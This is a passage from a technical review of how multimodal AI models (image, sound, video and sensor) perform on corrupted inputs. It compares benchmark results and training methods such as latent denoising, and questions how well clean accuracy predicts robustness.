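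### When accuracy rises but confidence gets worse

Some of these models seemed to benefit from corruption. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that lower image quality can improve results for a model, a task or even a single question. Saxena and colleagues found average gains of less than half a point, which they caution may be noise.

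Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) examined such gains in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. Their benchmark, Bench-C, applies 19 corruptions at five severities to 849 multiple-choice questions. For each of 13 VLMs, they recorded the final choice and the probability the model gave to every answer option. They found that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making these probabilities less trustworthy.

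Accuracy depends only on a model's top choice, so it misses changes in probability that leave that choice the same. For example, if corruption lowers a model's probability for the correct option from 90% to 60%, the model still answers correctly. If a few low-confidence wrong answers become right at the same time, accuracy rises even though the model has become less reliable on questions it could already answer.

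Sui and colleagues measure this with a Robustness Alignment Score (RAS). For each question, they calculate the mismatch between the model's confidence and its correctness, which is 1 minus the top answer's probability if that answer is right and the probability itself if it is wrong. RAS is the mismatch on the clean image minus the mismatch on the corrupted image, so a negative score means that corruption increased the mismatch. In the example, the mismatch rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so RAS is −0.3. The score includes an extra penalty when the mismatch grows while the model becomes more certain, and another when the mismatch shrinks while the model becomes less certain.

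The next table groups all the pairs of clean and corrupted questions by whether the answer was right. The last column is each group's share of the pairs multiplied by its average RAS, which gives the group's contribution to the overall score of about −0.080.

| Clean answer, then corrupted answer | Share of pairs | Average RAS | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 39.9% | −0.019 | −0.008 |
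| Right, wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 | −0.085 |
| Wrong, right | 4.8% | +0.462 | +0.022 |
| Wrong, wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 | −0.009 |

Corruption changed 12.0% of answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 7 points although 16.8% of answers switched. The damage that accuracy does not measure, shown in the first and last rows, makes up only about a fifth of the overall score. Most of the decline measured by RAS comes from answers that changed from right to wrong, which also lower accuracy.

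Bench-C gives the clearest evidence of any VLM benchmark here that clean accuracy predicts how models rank on corrupted images, with a correlation of 0.98 between clean and corrupted accuracy. It seems to show just as clearly that more accurate models lose more points under corruption, with a correlation of +0.86 between clean accuracy and the drop in points. Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate model on clean images, has the largest drop, from 66.7% to 55.2%, while Emu3-Chat, the least accurate, falls only from 35.2% to 31.1%.

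But Emu3-Chat had little accuracy above guessing to begin with. If guessing gives 25%, as with four options, Emu3-Chat lost about 40% of its accuracy above guessing and Qwen2.5-VL lost about 28%. Measured this way, the correlation across the 13 models changes from +0.86 to −0.45. The exact figure depends on the number of options, which may vary between questions, but the change is too large to say confidently that the best models are the most fragile.

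The choice of questions also limits what Bench-C can establish. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept those for which corruption changed the answers of three small VLMs, while also favouring variety. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the drops are probably larger than on an ordinary set of questions, as the paper acknowledges.

### Results from other benchmarks

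Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) built MLLM-IC, which covers 40 types of corruption and 34 narrow abilities, such as recognising parts of objects. The supplement to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* gives clean and corrupted accuracy for 11 models on a reduced version of the benchmark with 50 questions per ability.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B score highest on both clean and corrupted images, with Gemini falling from 79.7% to 73.2% and Qwen from 78.7% to 71.9%. GPT-4o is the main exception, ranking fourth on clean images with 70.5% but eighth on corrupted ones with 62.2%, the largest drop of any model. Two older open models, Honeybee and TransCore-M, score within half a point of GPT-4o on clean images but 3 to 4 points higher on corrupted ones.

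The next table compares the VLM benchmarks that have enough published figures. A positive number in the last column means that models with higher clean accuracy lose more points under corruption.

| Test | Models | Clean and corrupted accuracy | Clean accuracy and drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues, MMBench | 9 | 0.85 | −0.50 |
| Saxena and colleagues, MMMU-Pro | 9 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| *BRUCE*, ScienceQA chemistry | 7 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
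| *BRUCE*, MathVista | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sui and colleagues, Bench-C | 13 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Qiu and colleagues, reduced MLLM-IC | 11 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

(The table leaves out the MMJEE results because so few answers were right.)

The correlations in the first column are all high, but partly because most of these tests include some very weak models. MiniGPT-4, for example, comes last on both the clean MLLM-IC questions (27.7%) and the corrupted ones (28.3%). Among models with similar clean scores, clean accuracy predicts the order on corrupted images much less reliably, as GPT-4o's result shows.

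The correlations in the last column are mostly positive, but weak models again account for some of this, because a model that starts near chance can't lose much accuracy. Without MiniGPT-4, the MLLM-IC correlation drops from 0.62 to 0.49. MMBench is the only test with a clearly negative correlation. It is also the only one where every model scores above 85% on clean images, so none started near chance.

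The benchmarks also differ in which corruptions do the most harm. Compression is the second most harmful group in MLLM-IC, where it lowers the average score from 65.0% to 56.2%, but JPEG compression barely affected Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5 on MMBench. Differences in the models, the questions, and the type and strength of compression may all contribute. For corruptions without a natural limit, *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* describes setting the highest level at the most damage that still leaves an image recognisable to people. A model's average accuracy on corrupted images is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under a particular type and strength of corruption.

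All of these tests corrupt images with software. For *R-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also photographed real corruption. They drove a robot through buildings, streets and garages and photographed each scene first cleanly, then with a problem such as an obstacle in front of the lens or a shaking camera. They used software to add corruptions from later stages, such as compression and transmission errors, making 33 types in total.

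Their results suggest that real-world corruption is harder for models than most corruption added by software. GPT-4o, the best of 20 models, scored 0.533 on real-world corruptions and 0.666 on compression. People scored 0.629 and 0.684 on the same two groups, so some of the loss reflects missing information. But GPT-4o trailed people by 0.096 on real-world corruptions and by only 0.018 on compression. If this holds for newer models, benchmarks that use only software corruption may overestimate how well models handle bad photographs.

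R-Bench can't be used to test the ranking or degradation claim directly, because the paper does not list separate clean scores. It ranks models by the average of two measures, absolute and relative robustness. Absolute robustness is the score on damaged images. Relative robustness is the score on clean images multiplied by the similarity between the model's answers to the clean and damaged versions, so it increases with clean accuracy as well as stability. For example, a model with a clean score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 gets 0.63, while one with a clean score of 0.6 whose answers never change gets 0.60.

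Li and colleagues multiply by the clean score because self-consistency alone can be high even for a consistently bad model. MMCBench (Zhang and colleagues, January 2024) covers more than 100 models that turn images or speech into text, or text into images or speech. It relies on self-consistency, so it doesn't show whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted inputs.

### Newer models and text in images

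Some of the most recent benchmarks test how well models read text in images, where small details matter. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) covers closed and open VLMs, as well as systems in which a text-recognition program passes its output to GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash. Its overall index is the geometric mean of clean accuracy, the share of clean accuracy retained on average under corruption, and the share retained under the worst corruption.

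That index gives clean accuracy less weight than it seems to. Average retention is average corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so multiplying it by clean accuracy gives average corrupted accuracy. The index is therefore the cube root of the product of average corrupted accuracy and worst-case retention. If two models have the same average corrupted accuracy, the one that loses a smaller share of its accuracy in its worst case ranks higher.

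Worst cases dominate the results of *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), a test of reading the script used for Hindi and several other languages. On clean images, most systems scored within a few points of each other, with Claude Opus 4.7 slightly ahead at 98.0. Blur and low resolution then separated them. EasyOCR, a conventional text-recognition program, and the general-purpose Qwen models hardly changed, while the specialist model DeepSeek-OCR had an overall character error rate of 111.8% under blur. (The rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra characters as errors.)

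Yet DeepSeek-OCR also had the lowest median error of any system, at between 1.2% and 1.5%. It read most images almost perfectly but got stuck repeating text on 2 to 3% of images, in one case producing an output 71.6 times as long as the correct text. Unlimited-OCR, another specialist model, blocks repeated phrases as it writes, and its longest output under blur was only 3.8 times the correct length. Its median error was higher, at about 2.4%, but its mean error under blur was 6.4%, compared with 73.7% for DeepSeek-OCR. The better model under blur depends on whether a user cares more about typical pages or rare severe failures, so the paper recommends publishing the median error and the share of catastrophic failures alongside the mean.

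## Benchmarks with sound, video and other sensors

A model that takes in sound, video or sensor readings can use its other inputs when one is damaged, but it also has more ways to fail. The ranking claim holds up well in benchmarks that compare finished models of very different ability, but badly in a comparison of training methods with nearly equal clean scores. Evidence on the degradation claim is again mixed, but the most detailed test of models that take text, pictures and sound supports it, unlike most of the VLM benchmarks. Correlations and averages in this section are calculated from the published tables unless otherwise attributed.

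### An early test across many kinds of input

In *MULTIBENCH*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) assembled 15 datasets with ten kinds of input. The tasks include spotting sarcasm in video clips, predicting deaths in intensive care from hourly measurements, and tracking an object that a robot arm is pushing. They compared 20 methods for building and training models that combine inputs, changing only the method under test. To test robustness, they cropped images, misspelled words, cut stretches out of time series and removed whole inputs.

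Relative robustness here means accuracy on the damaged inputs, not the before-and-after measure of the same name described earlier. Effective robustness here means how slowly accuracy falls as the damage increases, after equalising the methods' clean accuracy. Methods with better clean performance tended to have higher relative robustness but lower effective robustness. Accuracy fell especially fast for three strong methods: MulT, a transformer in which each input attends to the other; CCA, which trains the model so that its predictions from two inputs agree; and MVAE, which learns partly by reconstructing its inputs.

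These two results are compatible for any line with a slope between 0 and 1. They support the ranking claim and count against the degradation claim, at least for the fairly small models of 2021.

The evidence is weaker than the range of datasets suggests, because each point on the charts summarises a method across several datasets. Some datasets use accuracy and others use squared error, so the results need a common scale before they can be averaged, and the choice of scale affects how the methods rank. Suppose the methods differ by 2 points on one dataset and by 20 on another. In a plain average, the second dataset would determine the order. Rescaling each dataset so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1 would make the 2-point difference count as much as the 20-point one, even if the smaller difference were mostly noise.

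The methods also weren't all given the same tests. Liang and colleagues had trouble adapting some of the stronger ones, including MulT, to new kinds of data. A method that runs mainly on the datasets it was designed for will start from a high clean score, so its score can fall further. MCTN uses only one input after training, so damage to the others can't affect it.

### Fourteen models on text, pictures and sound

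SCEval, the test by Kang and colleagues that checks whether people can still interpret the corrupted inputs, covers much newer models. Its 273 multiple-choice questions are about videos or images with sound and accompanying text. The team applied four kinds of corruption to the text, seven to the pictures and three to the sound, each at four severities. They tested 14 models, of which six are proprietary (all versions of Google's Gemini) and eight are open or mostly open.

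At the highest severity, visual noise, dropped words and shuffled words did the most harm, each lowering the models' scores by about 11 points on average. Low resolution lowered scores by less than one point. The next table compares the two groups of models at that severity.

| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.1% | 69.2% |
| Average drop, text corruptions | 8.3 | 9.1 |
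| Average drop, visual corruptions | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Average drop, sound corruptions | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Average drop, all 14 corruptions | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Drop under visual noise alone | 11.6 | 11.3 |

The proprietary models score 10.9 points higher than the open models on clean inputs but lose slightly more to visual noise. The losses are close largely because one open model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, lost only 3.3 points, while the other seven open models lost 12.4 on average.

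Over all 14 corruptions, the proprietary models' performance dropped less than that of the open models. The paper's summary labels the row of gaps "proprietary minus open", but for the drops it subtracts the proprietary figure from the open one, so the positive gaps in that row mean that the proprietary models did better.

The proprietary models lead the open ones by 10.9 points on clean accuracy and by about 12 points on average corrupted accuracy (75.5% against 63.6%), because corruption lowers their accuracy by about one point less. Kang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the clean advantage does not translate proportionally into robustness, since the difference in the drop is much smaller than the clean lead.

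The same pattern holds for individual models. Clean and corrupted accuracy rank them in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.98), and models with higher clean accuracy tended to lose fewer points on average (correlation −0.75 between clean accuracy and average drop). On the straight line used earlier, each extra point of clean accuracy came with about 1.14 extra points of corrupted accuracy. The negative correlation also appears within each group, at −0.72 for the Gemini models and −0.81 for the open ones, so it doesn't come only from a difference between the two groups.

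This result supports the degradation claim better than most of the VLM benchmarks did. The usual biases, luck on the clean test and a floor set by guessing, work against the claim because they tend to make high scorers look more fragile. The floor had little effect here, since every model scored at least 64% on clean inputs, compared with 28% to 38% when given only the question and the answer options. It also had little effect on MMBench, the one VLM test with a similar result.

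Still, the 14 models come from a handful of families, so they are not independent cases. The result also depends on the type of corruption. For visual noise alone, the correlation between clean accuracy and the drop in accuracy is only −0.30.

Annotators filtered the damaged inputs, keeping 95.6% of the pictures and sound clips at the lowest severity but only 63.9% at the highest, where they rejected 83% of the pictures with covered regions. The remaining inputs probably belong to easier questions, which would explain why some models seem to improve when their inputs get worse. Covered regions, changed brightness, muted sound and removed sound account for most of the rejections. Leaving out these four corruptions weakens the correlation from −0.75 to −0.67, so the filtering doesn't explain the pattern.

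Some of the accuracy is lost because corruption removes information needed to answer the questions. Kang and colleagues therefore compared the models with people on questions whose original answer was still correct after corruption. Under the worst visual corruption, the models lost 11.0 points and people lost 2.2. With all three inputs badly damaged, the models lost 15.5 points and people lost 4.6. Most of the models' loss therefore came from failing to use evidence that people could still use.

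### Damage to several inputs at once

Real faults often occur together. A cheap phone in a noisy street records poor sound and poor video, and software that transcribes the speech then produces poor text. Kang and colleagues tested such combinations on four of their models and compared the results with the simple prediction that the combined drop equals the sum of the drops from damaging each input alone.

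The combined drop was smaller than the sum on average for all four models and all four combinations of inputs. The gap between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.9 to 22.6 points, though five of the 16 averages were not statistically significant. One case, in which the models faced dropped words and visual noise, both at the highest severity, shows what lies behind these averages:

| Model | Clean | Words dropped | Visual noise | Both, predicted by adding | Both, actual |
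|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 67.4% | 67.8% | 54.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6% | 64.1% | 70.4% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5% | 63.1% | 65.4% | 54.1% | 65.1% |

Some overlap is inevitable, because a model can get the same question wrong only once, but this explains little of the gap. If noise and dropped words caused errors independently, Gemini 3 Flash would score about 56%, only 2 points above the sum-based prediction. It actually scored 71.4%, which is higher than the 67.4% it would score if noise affected only questions it already got wrong because of dropped words.

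All four models did better when both inputs were damaged than when only the words were dropped. Adding noise to a picture should not help a model read a sentence with missing words, so chance or some difference between the two sets of runs probably contributed. Filtering can't be the cause, because annotators didn't filter the text and rejected only about 2% of the noisy pictures.

Filtering does affect the combinations that include sound. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 71.4% accuracy with text and pictures damaged, and 76.8% with sound damaged as well. Annotators rejected many examples in which part of the clip was muted, and the remaining ones were probably easier. The largest gap in the study, 22.6 points, comes from this set of conditions, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Adding up single-input drops overestimates combined damage, but these data aren't enough to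 derive a reliable alternative formula.

With heavy visual noise, all 14 models were between 0.5 and 3.6 points more accurate when the text was badly damaged than when it was mildly damaged. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model may change which input it relies on when the damage to the text is more visible. That would be a real case of the re-weighting in the theoretical example with two inputs, but they didn't test it. The differences amount to at most ten questions, and all the models answered the same set of questions, so a quirk in that set could have shifted all 14 results in the same direction.

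Combined damage also made errors harder to catch. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers that came with high stated confidence rose from 11.5% on clean inputs to 28.0% when all three inputs were badly damaged. The other three models showed similar increases. The models also failed on the same questions more often. On clean inputs, 17 questions were missed by at least ten of the 14 models, compared with 122 under the worst combination. Checking one model's answers against another's would therefore be less reliable when the inputs are poor.

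### Spoken conversation

Speech varies in ways, such as accent, age and hesitation, that have no close equivalent in pictures. *VCB Bench* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) tested nine voice models in Chinese with recordings of real people. Where possible, the same speaker recorded a request normally and then again with an accent, in a noisy place or with mistakes in the wording. The team also used software to change the volume and speed and to imitate a poor connection. GPT-4o graded transcripts of the models' spoken replies, so the scores measure answer quality rather than the share of correct answers.

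Models that handled ordinary spoken requests well also tended to score well under interference. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.82 for variations in the speaker, 0.95 for noise and connection problems, and 0.87 for flawed wording. These figures are approximate, because the ordinary score covers 1,365 requests but the interference tests re-record only some of them.

The models with the highest scores often weren't the ones with the smallest drops. Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen3-Omni scored highest under variations in the speaker, averaging 88.6 and 87.9. But Hu and colleagues found some of the smallest drops in Qwen2.5-Omni and Baichuan-Audio, which averaged about 78. Qwen2.5-Omni's score didn't change with a Beijing accent or with faster speech. Someone choosing a voice assistant would still be better off with Fun-Audio-Chat, because its average was higher even when the speaker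 varied.

Hu and colleagues report that the two leading models also degraded little, so high scores and small drops can go together. A model with a reasonable score on ordinary speech can still degrade badly. GLM-4-Voice scored above 80 on the normal recordings but below 40 under some of the hardest conditions, which for most models were echo, fast speech and elderly speakers. Although GLM-4-Voice and Baichuan-Audio both scored 82.2 on ordinary requests, GLM-4-Voice averaged more than 4 points lower under variations in the speaker.

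### Training methods with nearly equal clean scores

The models compared so far differ widely in ability, which makes their ranking stable. The differences between training methods are usually much smaller. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods meant to help models cope with unfamiliar data. One set of tests used short videos with sound of people, animals and cartoon characters performing seven actions, such as eating or swimming. Each model was trained on two of these three groups and tested on the third, so even the clean score measures performance on an unfamiliar kind of video.

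They then added wind noise to the sound or out-of-focus blur to the video. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, followed by the method's rank. ERM is ordinary training on the pooled data.

| Training method | Clean | Wind noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 70.95% (1) | 69.38% (2) | 62.22% (1) |
| SimMMDG | 70.81% (2) | 70.90% (1) | 57.99% (7) |
| MBCD | 70.17% (3) | 68.51% (3) | 61.96% (2) |
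| JAT | 69.75% (4) | 66.84% (5) | 57.59% (8) |
| CMRF | 69.35% (5) | 65.13% (9) | 59.43% (6) |
| ERM | 68.93% (6) | 68.16% (4) | 60.14% (5) |
| RNA-Net | 68.75% (7) | 66.22% (7) | 60.15% (4) |
| GMP | 68.72% (8) | 66.70% (6) | 60.75% (3) |
| NEL | 67.94% (9) | 65.33% (8) | 56.75% (9) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that clean performance does not reliably predict robustness. Their main evidence comes from blur, where SimMMDG fell from second to seventh, although it came first under wind noise. They also say that MOOSA rose to first under blur, but it was already first on clean inputs. The clean ranking predicted the ranking under wind noise fairly well (a correlation of 0.77) but the ranking under blur poorly (0.35).

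The small spread in clean scores explains much of this. The nine methods lie within 3.0 points of each other on clean inputs, but their losses under blur range from 8.0 to 12.8 points, a spread of 4.9, so the losses largely determine the final order. The same losses would hardly have changed the ranking in SCEval, where clean scores span 20 points.

Random variation in training also reorders methods that are this close. Dong and colleagues trained each method three times from different random starting points, and the standard deviation between runs was typically about 1.5 points. Suppose one method is truly a point better than another. With three runs of each, the worse method would still come out ahead about one time in five. If the clean and corrupted tests had independent errors of this size, they would disagree about the order of the two methods about a third of the time, even if corruption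 affected both equally. (In practice some of the luck would carry over, because the same trained models take both tests.)

Chance is a less convincing explanation for SimMMDG's fall. SimMMDG ranked first or second on clean inputs in all three runs, but under blur it lost 4 points more than MOOSA. The difference was 5.8 points on videos of people and 5.5 on cartoons, but only 0.9 on videos of animals.

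Dong and colleagues suggest that methods which balance the inputs, or reduce competition between them, are more robust to blur. The table supports this only weakly. The top three methods, MOOSA, MBCD and GMP, fit the description, but so do CMRF and NEL, which rank sixth and last. Ordinary training comes fifth, within a point of third place.

### Which sensor a model depends on

In the same video test, removing the sound lowered the models' scores by 0.3 to 3.2 points, while removing the video lowered them by 36.5 to 43.9. For most methods, removing the sound even improved results on videos of people. Dong and colleagues checked whether a weak audio encoder was responsible. A stronger one, trained on sound alone, reached only 28.5%, compared with 66.8% for video alone, so the soundtracks probably contain much less information about the actions. A model like this will look robust to wind noise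 largely because it makes little use of sound.

Sometimes the data don't settle which input matters most. Dong and colleagues also trained models to diagnose motor faults from vibration and sound at one rotation speed, then tested them at another. The models had the same data and the same basic networks, and differed in the training method. Four of the nine are shown here:

| Training method | Both sensors | Vibration missing | Sound missing | Noise added |
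|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCD | 63.3% | 53.1% | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| GMP | 58.7% | 18.6% | 55.8% | 18.8% |
| RNA-Net | 56.1% | 16.1% | 67.6% | 23.3% |
| CMRF | 49.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 21.9% |

With six possible diagnoses, chance accuracy is about 17%. MBCD, the most accurate method with both sensors working, kept most of its accuracy without vibration but fell to chance without sound. RNA-Net fell to chance without vibration but was more accurate without sound than with both sensors. An engineer could not predict from the first column alone which sensor failure would disable which model.

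The last column shows the floor effect described earlier. Noise reduced the accuracy of all nine methods towards chance, to between 16.6% and 27.6%, so methods with higher clean accuracy tended to drop more (correlation 0.82).

Self-driving cars face the same problem when they combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Heavy rain or a dirty lens may spoil one sensor and leave the other usable. The effect on the car depends partly on how its network combines the two signals. Liang and colleagues describe several general designs. To illustrate them with a simplified case, let c be a feature computed from the camera and l one computed from the LiDAR, and suppose a LiDAR failure sets l to zero.

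- A network that multiplies the two features gets c × l, which is now zero. The camera's information disappears too.
- Tensor fusion attaches a constant 1 to each feature before multiplying, which gives four terms: c × l, c, l and 1. The product is lost, but c survives by itself.
- A gated network computes c × h(l), where h(l) is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the camera's signal gets through. If the failed LiDAR makes h(l) equal to 0.1, the network discards 90% of a perfectly good camera signal.
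- Late fusion processes each sensor separately and places c and l side by side. The camera's feature is untouched, but the final layers have to cope with a misleading value of l.

Gating can also help if the gate learns to recognise a bad reading, because it can then suppress the damaged input instead of the good one. This is harder with a corrupted sensor than with one that produces no signal, because the corrupted sensor may produce features that look normal.

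Even when a network's design preserves the good signal, training must teach the network to use that signal alone. One common way to do this is to hide an input at random during training. When Dong and colleagues did this with ordinary training on the action videos, accuracy with both inputs stayed almost the same, at 68.9%. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.2% with video alone and from 28.5% to 32.7% with sound alone. Hiding inputs does not guarantee robustness, however, since MBCD also does so during training and its accuracy fell to chance when the motor's sound was missing.

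## Experiments that change one model and measure both scores

The most direct test of the trade-off claim is to train the same model with and without one change, then compare accuracy on clean and corrupted data. In such tests, a change raises one accuracy and lowers the other less often than the claim suggests. Two recent training methods for multimodal models raised both. Training against adversarial attacks lowers clean accuracy and protects models from attacks, but models trained this way often perform worse on images with fog, blur or low contrast.

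Even when both accuracies rise, a trade-off could appear with further tuning, as in the earlier example with two inputs. To rule this out, a researcher would have to strengthen the change step by step and measure both accuracies each time. None of the experiments on multimodal models below does this.

### Noise in the training images

The simplest change is to add noise to the training images. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding Gaussian noise to the whole image, a standard method, made image classifiers more robust but less accurate on clean images. Cutout, another standard method, which blanks out a random square, improved clean accuracy but not robustness.

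Patch Gaussian adds noise only to a randomly placed patch of the image, and it improved both clean accuracy and robustness. This is plausibly because the rest of the image keeps its fine detail, which the network can still learn to use. The effect of noise training on clean accuracy therefore depended on where the noise went, which is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between the two scores.

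### Latent denoising

Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, apply a similar idea inside a VLM. They leave the training images alone and damage some of the visual tokens that pass from the connector to the language model. Ordinary VLM training rewards only the right words in the answer, so nothing directly rewards the language model for keeping an accurate record of the picture. Latent denoising adds such a reward. For the version of LLaVA with a CLIP encoder, a training step works like this:

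1. The vision encoder, whose weights stay fixed, turns the image into 576 patch features, and the connector turns those into 576 visual tokens.
2. The training program mixes noise into about 10% of the tokens and replaces another 2% with a learned placeholder. It tends to choose important patches for the noise and unimportant ones for the placeholder, judging importance by how much attention the encoder pays to each patch.
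3. The language model processes all the tokens, damaged and undamaged, and predicts the answer to the question as usual.
4. Halfway through the language model, at layer 16 of 32, a small extra network reads the internal state at each damaged position and tries to reconstruct the encoder's original features for that patch.
5. The program adjusts the connector, the language model and the extra network to reduce the errors in both the answer and the reconstruction.

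A noised token is

z̃ = (1 − τ)z + τε

where z is the original token, ε is random noise and τ is a random number between 0 and 0.15. Even the worst-affected of these tokens therefore keeps 85% of its original value. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_lang + 0.10 L_rec + 0.025 L_rel + 0.025 L_con

L_lang is the usual penalty for wrong words. L_rec measures how much each reconstruction's direction differs from that of the original features. L_rel penalizes the loss of resemblance between patches that originally resembled each other, and L_con favors reconstructions that are closer to their own patch than to the other damaged patches. After training, the developer discards the extra network and switches off the damage, so the finished model runs at the same speed as before.

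Parikh and colleagues used denoising to train two versions of LLaVA, one with a CLIP encoder and one with SigLIP, and to further train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model. They compared each with a version trained without denoising. To test robustness, they applied noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to the images in 11 benchmarks. The next table gives rounded averages, calculated from the published scores, for ten of these benchmarks. It leaves out MME, which has a different scale. The corrupted figures are for the highest severity.

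| Model | Training | Clean | Corrupted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | Ordinary | 52.5 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | Denoising | 53.4 | 48.6 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA with SigLIP | Ordinary | 52.8 | 45.7 | 7.2 |
| LLaVA with SigLIP | Denoising | 55.2 | 48.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 75.9 | 56.0 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Denoising | 77.7 | 59.0 | 18.8 |

Both accuracies rose in all three models, and the average drop shrank. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and how they relate, severe noise lowered the accuracy of the ordinary LLaVA with CLIP from 61.9% to 57.4%, and that of the denoising version from 63.5% to 60.4%. Denoising's advantage on GQA grew with the noise, from 1.6 points on clean images to 2.2 under moderate noise and 3.0 under severe noise.

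Within each model, the change that raised clean accuracy also reduced the loss. Comparing only the three ordinary models could suggest that accuracy comes at the expense of stability, because Qwen2.5-VL is far more accurate than either LLaVA model but loses about three times as many points. Much of Qwen's larger drop comes from reading text and charts, which the LLaVA models did badly even on clean images. On ChartQA, LLaVA with CLIP scored 18.1%, so it had few points to lose.

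At the highest severity, corrupted scores rose in all 132 comparisons (11 benchmarks, four kinds of damage and three models), but the drop from clean accuracy grew in 16, 13 of them with LLaVA with SigLIP. On MMBench, for instance, that model's clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.7% and its accuracy under severe noise from 52.2% to 55.3%, so the drop widened from 12.3 to 13.4 points. A user with noisy images would still prefer the denoising version.

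Clean scores fell in only three of 54 cases. MME fell for LLaVA with CLIP and for Qwen2.5-VL, and ScienceQA fell by 0.3 points for LLaVA with CLIP. Corrupted scores rose in all three cases, which is the pattern a trade-off would produce, but the changes are small and the tables give one score per model with no margin of error. Some scores are visibly unsteady. The denoising version of LLaVA with CLIP scored 36.2% on clean MMMU images and 37.3% under severe noise, although noise is unlikely to improve accuracy.

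These results are more convincing because the model was trained on lightly disturbed tokens but tested on blurred and snowy photographs, so it can't have succeeded by memorising the test corruptions. Parikh and colleagues also looked for a mechanism. They took the language model's internal representations of 5,000 ImageNet photographs at every layer and classified each photograph by its nearest neighbours. Denoising raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points, with the largest gains in layers 10 to 15. This suggests that the language model retains more of the encoder's visual information. The photographs were clean, though, so the test doesn't show directly why the model performs better on corrupted images.

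It would have helped to test a version with the same extra supervision but no damaged tokens. Parikh and colleagues calculate the extra losses only at damaged positions, and they tried removing the noise or the placeholders, but not both while keeping the supervision. The benefit could therefore come largely from teaching the model to preserve visual features, whether or not they are damaged first.

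The other is a record of corrupted accuracy as training noise increases. When Parikh and colleagues doubled the share of noised tokens to 20%, clean scores fell below those of the standard setting on all 14 benchmarks they list. They do not report corrupted scores for the 20% setting. If those scores rose, stronger denoising would improve robustness but lower clean accuracy, and this trade-off would begin only above the standard setting.

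### Sound and video encoders that work alone

Yarici and AlRegib (2026), in *MER-DG*, found a similar improvement in both scores for a smaller model that recognises actions from video and sound. They used EPIC-Kitchens, which contains clips of people doing things like cutting, washing and pouring. The model trains on clips from two kitchens and is tested on clips from a third, so "clean" here means undamaged clips from a kitchen the model has never seen.

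They argue that training two encoders together makes each too dependent on the other. In a quiet kitchen, the sound of a knife coincides with its movement, and the model learns to rely on that match, which no longer holds in a noisy kitchen. Their measurements fit this account. A video encoder trained alone reached 59.46% in the unseen kitchen, while the video encoder from the joint model reached only 56.53% when tested by itself. The full joint model, which also used sound, scored 59.09%, so adding sound did not improve on training with video alone.

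Their remedy is an extra penalty that keeps each encoder's features varied. It has two parts. For an encoder with D features, the first part is

L_marg = (1/D) Σ max(0, 1 − σ_d)

where σ_d is the standard deviation of feature d across a batch of clips. This penalises features that hardly vary. The second part is

L_spec = −(1/D) ln det(C + εI)

where C is the table of correlations between features and ε is a tiny constant. This penalises features that duplicate one another. With two uncorrelated features, the determinant is 1 and the penalty is zero. If their correlation is 0.9, the determinant falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the penalty rises to about 0.83. The idea is that a varied set of features will include some that still work when the coincidences of the training kitchens disappear.

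Yarici and AlRegib then disturbed one input at a time, either by adding Gaussian noise to an encoder's output or by replacing the output with zeros to simulate a missing input.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Drop, ordinary | Drop, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.09% | 62.82% | – | – |
| Weaker noise on video | 55.72% | 60.04% | 3.37 | 2.78 |
| Stronger noise on video | 51.14% | 56.27% | 7.95 | 6.55 |
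| Weaker noise on sound | 57.18% | 61.64% | 1.91 | 1.18 |
| Stronger noise on sound | 54.73% | 59.86% | 4.36 | 2.96 |
| Video missing | 38.47% | 43.18% | 20.62 | 19.64 |
| Sound missing | 48.15% | 54.27% | 10.94 | 8.55 |

The penalty raised accuracy in every row and reduced every drop, but the noise rows may overstate its benefit. The noise had a fixed standard deviation of 0.5 or 1, while the penalty pushes the features to vary by at least 1. Used alone, the first part of the penalty raised clean accuracy to 62.55%, which it could have done only if some features in the ordinary model varied by less than 1. The same noise would then be smaller relative to the improved model's features. Adding noise to the raw video and sound would have avoided this problem.

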